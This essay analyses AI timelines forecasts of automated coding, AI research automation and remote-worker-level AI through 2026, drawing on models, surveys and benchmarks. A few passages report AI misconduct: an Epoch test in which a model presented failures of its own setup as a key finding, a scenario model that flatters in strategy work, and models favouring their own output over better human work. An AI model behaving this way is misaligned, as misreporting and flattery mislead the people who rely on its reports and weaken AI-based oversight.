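Stage one ends with the AC. The December model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, until it reaches the length an AC would need. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, says in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the time horizon is used only to set the effective compute required for an AC. The model then draws a curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, from today's estimated share to 100% at that level of compute.

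Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder (AC) needs. Kokotajlo's median estimate was tasks that take a person three years, and Lifland's was about 125 years. Kwa commented that either would be "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. The shape of the trend affects the forecast even more. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AC arrives in 2034, five years later, if every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time instead of each taking less than the last.

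Stage two runs from AC to SAR. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. In stage three, AI does all the research, and people can no longer contribute. The simulations of this stage range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the company gets more chips.

### From coding labor to better AI

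The same formulas apply in all three stages. Kwa summarized them in a comment after visiting the forecasters' office:

- **Coding labor:** *L* = (average of *G*⁻²)^(−½), where *G* is the human plus AI labor on each coding task. The tasks barely substitute for one another, so the slowest ones largely determine the total.
- **Experiments:** *X* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*Q*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *Q* is the square root of *L* and *K* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. The median guess for ρ is about −0.155.
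- **Research effort:** *R* = *T* × *X*, where *T* is research taste.
- **Software efficiency:** *S* grows at the rate *S*^(1−β) × *R*. The larger β is, the faster new improvements get harder to find.
- **Effective compute:** *E* = *C* × *S*, where *C* is training compute.

Higher effective compute makes AI more capable, so it can do more of the coding tasks and has better research taste. Both increase research effort, which raises effective compute further.

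The second formula is close to the one behind the ceilings in the debate over compute bottlenecks, but it includes a square root that reduces the value of extra coders, because a hundred people can't write a program a hundred times as fast as one. If coding labor grows 100-fold, *Q* grows tenfold, and with equal weights and the same number of chips, experiments go about 2.9 times as fast. Doubling coding labor from there adds only 15%, while doubling taste still doubles research effort. This is why taste dominates the later stages. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor, with taste unchanged, runs from 2 to 201, which covers nearly the whole range of opinion on compute bottlenecks.

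### Taste in standard deviations

The model assumes that human research taste follows a skewed bell curve, on which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7 and so learns 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. AI moves up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. It replaces people as it overtakes them, and the company's overall taste is the average of whoever is left. The average rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment.

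Three more standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7 again:

| Standard deviations above the median | Calculation | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 3.7² | about 14 |
| 9 | 3.7³ | about 50 |

The last row is roughly the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). If the best person is three standard deviations above the median, going twice that distance beyond the best person gives nine. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find 50 times better research ideas. Nobody could check, because on a bell curve only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median.

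The forecasters reply that the model slows the growth of taste as it approaches an assumed limit. They also asked twelve people about researchers at different levels, and found that a standard deviation near the top was worth about as much as one lower down. They advise taking this result with "a huge grain of salt", and the survey covers only the first row of the table. The new curve is at least more conservative than AI 2027's guess that a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with ten times the taste of today's best. The new formula puts the best researcher in a million companies of 1,000 people about six standard deviations above the median, with less than four times the taste of the best researcher in one company.

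Kwa also doubted that averaging is right, since a few top people set the direction for everybody else. If so, the model overstates how much AI contributes by replacing weaker staff, because the best people, whom AI replaces last, matter more than their weight in a plain average.

### When taste alone speeds up progress

The model's version of a self-sustaining software acceleration is a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's improving taste makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. It happens if taste improves faster than new discoveries get harder to find.

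In the December model's median case, successive doublings narrowly fail to get faster. Software has to become about 16 times as efficient for AI's taste to double, and by then each further percentage gain in efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. Because taste has only doubled, the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

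The inputs are so uncertain that 38% of the simulations with Lifland's estimates do have a taste-only singularity, and in 17% progress accelerates at least as sharply as it does in AI 2027. Progress can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

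The forecasters estimated how quickly AI's research taste improves by looking at how long AI had taken to go from weak to strong human performance on various other skills. This rate accounts for most of the difference from AI 2027. The method is better than a bare guess, but it assumes that research taste improves the way those skills did.

### Why full coding automation moved to the 2030s

The new model put SC in December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs. The old one had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether time horizons grew faster than exponentially, so the delay was between three and five years. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year version:

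| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it becomes an SC | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as well as labor | about 1 year |

Part of the two-year item comes from the old model not accounting for discoveries getting harder to find. In the new model, a company that permanently doubles its research effort ends up with software about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have, but the software then improves no faster than before. The rest comes from assuming smaller speed-ups on the way to SC, and about half of that reduction came from fixing a bug.

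So the forecasters moved their dates mostly because they found mistakes in their own work. Time horizons also grew more slowly than they had expected, but this slower AI progress explains perhaps 0.6 years of the five-year shift.

Their personal forecasts moved less than the model's did, because they hadn't fully trusted the old model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which he now means TED-AI, went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. Several newspapers reported a larger change because they compared the year that had seemed most likely in 2025 with the new model's median, and presented results from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's opinion.

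### A model with no separate research taste

In February 2026 Kwa published a model based on the AI Futures Model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa was uneasy about the role of time horizons, because changing one parameter describing their growth could move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049.

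His model tracks the fraction *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do, and treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work. People do the remaining tasks, so labor becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. At the 25% to 50% that Kwa assumed for January 2026, this is a factor of 1.33 to 2, and at 99% it is a factor of 100. Software then improves at the rate

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

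where *L* is human labor, *C* is compute and *S* is software efficiency. The fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and *f* never quite reaches 100%.

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and a rough calculation shows why. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute. Software was improving about fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grew 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase takes a little under six years. Automation would shorten this, while harder discoveries and slower growth in chips would lengthen it.

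In most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035, even though AI never has superhuman taste and people always do some of the work. So the forecast that AI will transform AI research within a decade doesn't depend on the ladder's upper rungs. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But his model shares much of its structure with the AI Futures Model, and its starting point is also a guess. If AI's contribution in January 2026 was a factor of 1.2, then *f* was 17%, and the same rough calculation gives a timeline about a year longer.

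The two models differ on whether the first two rungs are separate. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. If he is right, there may be no period when AI has mastered coding but still needs people to choose the experiments, and AC and SAR would arrive close together. His model can't show what happens after that, because fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Model come from superhuman taste.

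### April 2026: faster progress in coding

By April, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its time horizon measurements with a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with that trend. Both forecasters shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

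Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the AC forward by about six months. The new estimate may well be right, but it reflects a changed opinion about what an AC requires, not a measurement of how fast AI is progressing.

### August 2026: extrapolating the speed-up itself

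In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give most weight to a new method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and assume that the result grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. The doubling applies to uplift minus 1, which therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

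| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The choice of endpoint affects this forecast much less than it affects forecasts based on time horizons. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at the AC milestone instead of 20, and using that figure adds only about four months. The current uplift and its doubling time matter more, and both are poorly known. Kokotajlo set the current uplift at 2 as a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that gave 4.

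The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This implies a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 after a correction for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model being ahead of the company's usual trend. Employees probably overestimate the benefit, but Lifland and colleagues argue that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. Some of the apparent growth may also come from asking different people, because the earlier figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and another researcher he trusts think growth is slower.

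The update also includes a forecast based on revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same AC date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model of how chips, staff and automation affect progress, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

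The August version assigns a lower probability to very fast takeoffs because it accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would delay the milestones without making the forecasts wrong.

### Why the three forecasters disagree

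| Forecaster | Median for AC | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

All three think the AC could plausibly arrive in 2027, and they disagree mostly about how long it might take if it doesn't.

Kokotajlo stays close to the model's result. His date is earlier than May 2028 because, in the full model, uplift accelerates as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and AI speeds up its own development. He also compared events with AI 2027 and concluded that they were moving about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the AC in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

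Lifland starts with longer estimates and then adds time for mistakes that nobody has found yet. He did the same in 2025, when his median for SC was 2030 although the model gave December 2028, and he thinks the later date now looks better. He also expects a shortage of good training data to slow progress a little. Halstead thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%, partly because he thinks AI's reliability and honesty may improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the new bottleneck.

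Lifland's caution has held up better on this question, since the mistakes he allowed for in 2025 turned out to be real. But this is a single case, and both men have since twice moved their dates earlier. The gap between them has stayed at about two years throughout 2026, even though Kokotajlo's date is now much nearer. When a reader pointed this out in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning". The AI Futures Project published another revision on November 10.

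### A first measurement of experimental taste

In August, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, after seeing early results from a new benchmark. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presented the full results in October. AI models were given eight AI research problems, for which they designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate AI wrote all the code. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions. The models and the experts each had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

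TasteVal measures taste in nearly the same way as the AI Futures Model defines it. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 20 hours has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the expert's taste, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In Baig and colleagues' test, by contrast, the best AI model was well behind human experts at judging research proposals. One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal lets the AI learn from experiments as it goes, instead of asking it to judge ideas in advance.

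The growth rate matters more for takeoff. Since December 2025, the best models' taste by this measure has doubled every three months, or every 4.6 ECI points. In Kokotajlo's inputs, it doubled about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model, its probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

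They call this a naive extrapolation, and there are good reasons to doubt the new date. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because an expert's score may hardly improve in the second half of a run, so a slightly better researcher can match it in half the time. Companies care about both, but a takeoff driven by taste would need AI to keep finding better solutions after the easy ones run out. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component.

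The problems also came ready-made, with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' taste fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure. TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can decide which problems are worth studying, and the new ASI date is based on the assumption that this skill improves just as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration set out by Cunningham and colleagues, who required each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15% and had estimated a 9% increase without counting better experimental taste. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute about 15% more productive per point. That would meet the condition in most cases if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would meet the condition only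 under favorable assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

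## Where a competent remote worker falls on the ladder

Every milestone on the ladder below Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) measures skill at AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI's general abilities to improve along the way, but they set no test of those abilities before artificial superintelligence. To work out when AI could do a bookkeeper's or a recruiter's job, readers have to combine a scenario, a company's safety policy and a few definitions, which describe quite different workers.

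### The cheap remote worker in AI 2027

In the scenario, OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini in July 2027, a slimmed-down version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as less capable than Agent-3 but better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and as hugely useful for remote jobs. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence.

The comparison with OpenBrain's staff is about AI research. One reader objected that such a model might still be unable to replace workers in almost any other field. One of the scenario's authors replied that in other remote jobs the model would still be quite capable but would more likely match the median employee or do worse.

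The rest of the story fits this modest reading. Companies nearly stop hiring programmers, but consultants who help businesses adopt AI are doing better than ever. They would have much less to do if Agent-3-mini were Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker, which fits into existing jobs as they are. Even after Agent-4 has become better at AI research than any person, AI does only 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

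The remote worker launches as a product in July, after the superhuman coder (SC) in March and before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August. Agent-3 could perhaps have done much of the same remote work in the spring, but OpenBrain had planned to keep it in-house. OpenBrain changes its plan because its American competitors have released models that approach the automated coder it had in January.

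In the months after March, OpenBrain trains Agent-3's weaker skills, such as coordinating large groups. By June, Agent-3 is also helping with the company's strategic decisions, though it is not yet superhuman at this and tends to flatter. So in AI 2027, broader office skills come after automated coding partly because automated coding makes practice tasks for other skills easier to produce. That is plausible for work a company can score quickly, but less so for a job like managing a difficult client for a year.

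### Anthropic's remote-only researcher

Anthropic once used a much narrower standard. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the October 2024 version included a threshold for AI research. A model would reach that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which means growth in effective compute.

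In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two thresholds. This makes sense because automating a beginner's job might not speed up progress very much. The company would get as many beginners as its chips could run, but they would all share the same experiment compute and would still need senior staff to choose their projects.

Version 3.0 replaced this policy on February 24, 2026, and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admits that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected. The entry-level researcher threshold is a good example, because companies hire beginners partly for what they will be able to do in a few years. It is unclear whether an AI that does a beginner's current tasks but never grows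 into the job has fully automated it.

In AI 2027's timeline, an AI might meet this standard even before the SC arrives. In January 2027, two months before the SC and six months before the cheap remote worker, Agent-2 has near-expert engineering skills and below-average research taste, which sounds like a strong junior researcher.

It is hard to tell whether a real model has reached this level. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted, and the newsletter's own testers considered it a fully capable AI engineer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had the same model run a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup.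 An intern who made that mistake could still be useful because a supervisor would catch it, but an AI that needs that supervision has not fully automated the job.

### Three standards for the same phrase

"Remote-worker level" can therefore mean at least three things:

| Standard | Compared with SC and AC | Compared with SAR | Compared with TED-AI | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker in common remote jobs | Either order; after SC in AI 2027 | Probably earlier; one month earlier in AI 2027 | Earlier | Dependable routine work in many fields, with customers, colleagues and office software, for less than a salary |
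| Junior AI researcher | Probably before SC; could be before or after AC | Earlier | Earlier | Running experiments that others have chosen and noticing when a result is wrong |
| Expert in every screen-based job | Later | Later in the AI Futures Model | Essentially the same | The knowledge and judgment of top professionals in fields from law to finance |

Some of these positions follow from the definitions, and the rest are forecasts. An SAR can do the best researcher's whole job, so it can also do a junior researcher's. TED-AI can do 95% of remote jobs at least as well as top experts, so it can do most of them as well as an average worker. Even placing TED-AI after SAR is a forecast, because AI research could in principle be among the 5% of remote jobs that TED-AI can't do.

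SC's requirements for speed and number of copies also make the comparison harder, because office workers don't have to meet them. The Automated Coder (AC) drops those requirements, so it is the better rung for comparison. It still covers only software engineering, so an AC need not be able to process an insurance claim.

### Why research and office work could come apart

An AI could automate AI research and still be a poor office worker, because mistakes often do less harm in research. If an AI runs a hundred experiments and ninety are worthless, the other ten may easily justify running all hundred. But a company whose AI gets ten of every hundred invoices wrong may spend more on finding the errors than it saves. A bug in a large training run can still waste months of computing, but a research team can retest a promising result before relying on it, while an office worker's mistake may already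 have reached a customer.

AI companies also have far more to learn from in their own field, including their code, records of past experiments, and colleagues who can explain what went wrong. To automate their research, they have to fit AI into only one workplace, which they are free to reorganize. Ordinary office work is spread across thousands of companies, and much of what a good employee knows about each one isn't written down.

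Aschenbrenner answered that automated researchers would soon solve whatever problems remained. He may well be right about skills that better training methods can teach, but his answer is less convincing for knowledge that an AI can get only by working somewhere for a while.

The reverse could happen because most jobs don't require anyone to be the best in the world or to discover anything. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price sheet, following World Health Organization standards. In another, a government service representative answers an email about a retirement savings plan. An AI could learn to do thousands of tasks like these from examples and still be unable to choose a research team's next experiment. If research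 requires learning from very few examples, as Kokotajlo and Lifland think possible, the SAR could arrive years after competent office AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the first SC might already be an SAR, partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines and vice versa. The paradox is an equally good reason to think that an SAR might be unable to run a reception desk by email.

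### What AI can do in paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on general remote work. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects from many sectors, from the client's brief to the finished files. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

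In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Scale AI, one of the index's developers, reports that Manus earned $1,720. That is 1.2% of the total value of the index's projects, so the ones Manus completed were worth, on average, less than half the overall average.

Scale AI also found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders. A mediocre but conscientious freelancer would have avoided many of the latter.

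The rate has risen quickly since then:

| Results from | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from the Center's upgrades to the software around the models for those tests. The latest figure, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

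The best agent's odds of completing a project rose by a factor of about 27 in a little over a year, from one success per 39 failures to about seven successes per ten failures. The mid-2026 result is close to the same trend. If the odds rise by that factor again over the next year, the best agent will complete about 95% of the projects by late 2027. This extrapolates naively from three points, and the remaining projects may be hard in ways the first hundred were not. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 41.3% as a stable limit.

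The score does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelancers' jobs. If the successes cluster in certain trades, AI might already handle nearly everything in those trades and almost nothing in others. If they are spread evenly, AI fails at most projects in every trade, and a client who can't tell which results are good has to check them all. A project is also simpler than a job. It has a brief, a set of files and an end, while an employee has to remember what a customer agreed to months ago and notice problems that nobody mentioned.

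Different tests of office work rank the models in different orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, enough to show that the model can handle tasks that were impossible before. But he notes that Opus 5.5 still scores higher on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval. So the model that completes twice as many freelance projects is slightly worse at other professional tasks. An average worker's job probably includes both kinds of work.

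### Epoch AI's own jobs

In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents some tasks he does regularly. The agents failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Hong and colleagues expanded the test to work such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded each result against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

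The averages are easy to misread because the items on the list vary in difficulty. An AI can get credit for suggesting promising research directions and still fail to turn any of them into a usable experiment. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one in the same style, it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

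*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for companies that hope to use AI to check AI.

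The zero slightly understates what AI can do. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI has mastered them, AI will always fail most of those that remain. The tasks also come from a specialized research group, so they are closer to the junior researcher's standard than to the average office worker's.

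Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which several forecasts of AI research automation use to measure progress. Yet in the November results, they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models with similar ECI scores can evidently be at quite different distances from replacing a remote employee.

Together, the tests suggest that by November 2026 AI had not reached even the average worker's standard across common remote jobs, though it was quickly getting closer. They also fit AI 2027's ordering, which puts coding ahead of broader office work. They don't directly show whether competent office AI will arrive before the SAR, since nobody has built either.

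### Forecasts for every occupation

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard close to TED-AI. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Lifland's April 2026 median for TED-AI was around mid-2033, about fifteen years earlier.

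The wording of the question explains part of the gap. It sets a lower skill bar than TED-AI, the 90th percentile rather than top experts, but it covers every occupation rather than 95% of remote jobs. If AI outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short in a single occupation, the milestone would not be met. The date therefore depends on the slowest occupation, which could be one where AI has little data to learn from or where clients insist on a person. The panel's dates would be later still if they weren't conditional on the milestone being reached this century, because that condition excludes the possibility that AI takes longer or never gets there.

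The forecasts also date from April and May, before the Center for AI Safety published Fable 5's result. The highest published score on the Remote Labor Index was then 4.17%, a tenth of what Fable 5.2 reached in November. Some of the panel might now give earlier dates. But rapid progress on freelance projects is only weak evidence about when the last occupation will be automated, so a forecaster could reasonably make the date for an average remote worker years earlier while hardly changing the date for every profession.

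For the same reason, forecasts of 2047 and 2050 are no evidence against an early SAR. A forecaster can expect automated AI research by 2030 and still answer 2047 if they think that AI research will be among the first occupations AI masters, that some other profession will be the last, and that the automated researchers won't quickly close the gap between the two.

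## Is frontier AI research remote, screen-based work?

Forecasters who expect AI research to be among the first occupations AI masters usually assume that the whole job happens on a computer. Aschenbrenner made this part of his argument, and Eth and Davidson built it into their definition of full automation. It is fairly easy to show that AI researchers rarely have to be in a particular place, but much harder to show that their work never depends on something an AI couldn't get through a computer, such as a colleague's memory of a failed experiment or a technician's help in the data center.

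### Jobs that people can do from home

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used US surveys of what each occupation involves to estimate which jobs people can do from home. They ruled out an occupation if the survey answers met any of fifteen conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day, the average worker using email less than once a month, or repairing electronic equipment being very important to the job. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and about 46% of wages. They included all computer and mathematical occupations, which also scored 100% when Dingel and Neiman rated occupations by their own judgment.

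That perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test looks only for obvious obstacles. Preschool teachers and childcare workers passed too, since none of the fifteen conditions is about looking after small children. Dingel and Neiman call their 37% an upper bound and warn that people may be much more or less productive at home than at their usual workplace. They also point out that jobs people can do at home may depend on jobs they can't. For example, a data-center technician would fail the condition about electronic repairs, but researchers need technicians to maintain the computers that run their experiments.

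The surveys are also too coarse to describe a frontier AI company. They come from the O\*NET database, where the closest occupation is "computer and information research scientist". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) notes that the first task listed for that occupation, solving problems that involve hardware and software, could cover almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own taxonomy is much finer. Its six categories are deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating, and the last is about dealing with other people.

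### Sorting the tasks

| Where the work happens | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| On a computer | Reading papers, writing and debugging code, starting and watching experiments, analyzing results |
| Through other people | Winning a share of the chips, settling priorities, passing on unwritten knowledge, hiring, raising money |
| In the physical world | Building data centers, making, installing and repairing chips, collecting data from people |

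The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 described jobs that were mostly in the top row. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Even work that sounds physical often happened at a keyboard. One researcher dealt with failing machines by watching experiments and making sure they didn't crash halfway through. Another managed the supply of chips with a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs.

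Six of the eight also stressed communication, which mostly meant informal talk within a project. One was behind on messages from colleagues whose projects couldn't continue without an answer. Another said that much of the work is communication between people, but that few projects were trying to build an automated manager.

Only four of Owen's interviewees had helped develop large language models. Interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while two who worked at large scale described it as a serious challenge. Researchers at a frontier company therefore probably depend more on big clusters of chips, and on the people who maintain them, than most of the interviewees did.

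Some of what these researchers know isn't in any document. One said a lot of the job was fixing problems in large clusters that no research paper would mention. Another had to work out how a chip was designed to write faster code for it. But unwritten knowledge can still be available through a screen. An AI with access to the same chip can run the same tests and learn the same things. Knowledge that exists only in somebody's memory, like the reason the company gave up on a promising method two years ago, is harder for it to get. The AI can ask, but it has to know there is something to ask about and whom to ask.

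### Why the work suits a machine

Almost everything an AI researcher handles is digital, including the code, the training logs, the test scores and the model itself. This is true of few other scientists, and AI research has no equivalent of the lab bench. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reviews fourteen tasks of medical scientists and judges that only six require nothing beyond language, logic or mathematics. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely.

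Digital work is also easier to record and review than in-person work, such as a salesperson's lunch with a client. Owen suggests using screen recordings to measure how researchers spend their time, and Chan and colleagues propose time-tracking software. AI systems doing research would leave a much fuller record than people do. Chan and colleagues point out that these systems produce logs, written reasoning and internal data that others can inspect, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. If an experiment gives a strange result, another AI can reread every step that led to it and run the code again.

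This is a good reason to expect AI to take over the execution of research early, but a weaker reason to expect the same for choosing what to study. A screen recording shows the experiment a researcher ran, but not the ones they considered and rejected away from the computer. It may also omit why two teams agreed to drop a project, if they discussed it in person.

### What distance does to human teams

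The best argument against treating frontier AI research as remote, screen-based work is that researchers use their screens only to carry out research, and decide what to do by talking to one another. This part of the work seems to suffer most when they are far apart.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more, using about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They counted a work as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing its sources, which suggests it had replaced them. Among papers, 28% were disruptive when the team was in one place and 22% when its members were more than 600 kilometers apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%.

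Most of that gap seems to come from differences between the teams. With controls for field, period, team size, individual authors and other factors, working remotely lowers the chance of a disruptive paper only from 20.4% to 19.5%, and of a disruptive patent from 58.2% to 56.5%. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average. A frontier AI company that spread its staff around the world might not notice a loss this small.

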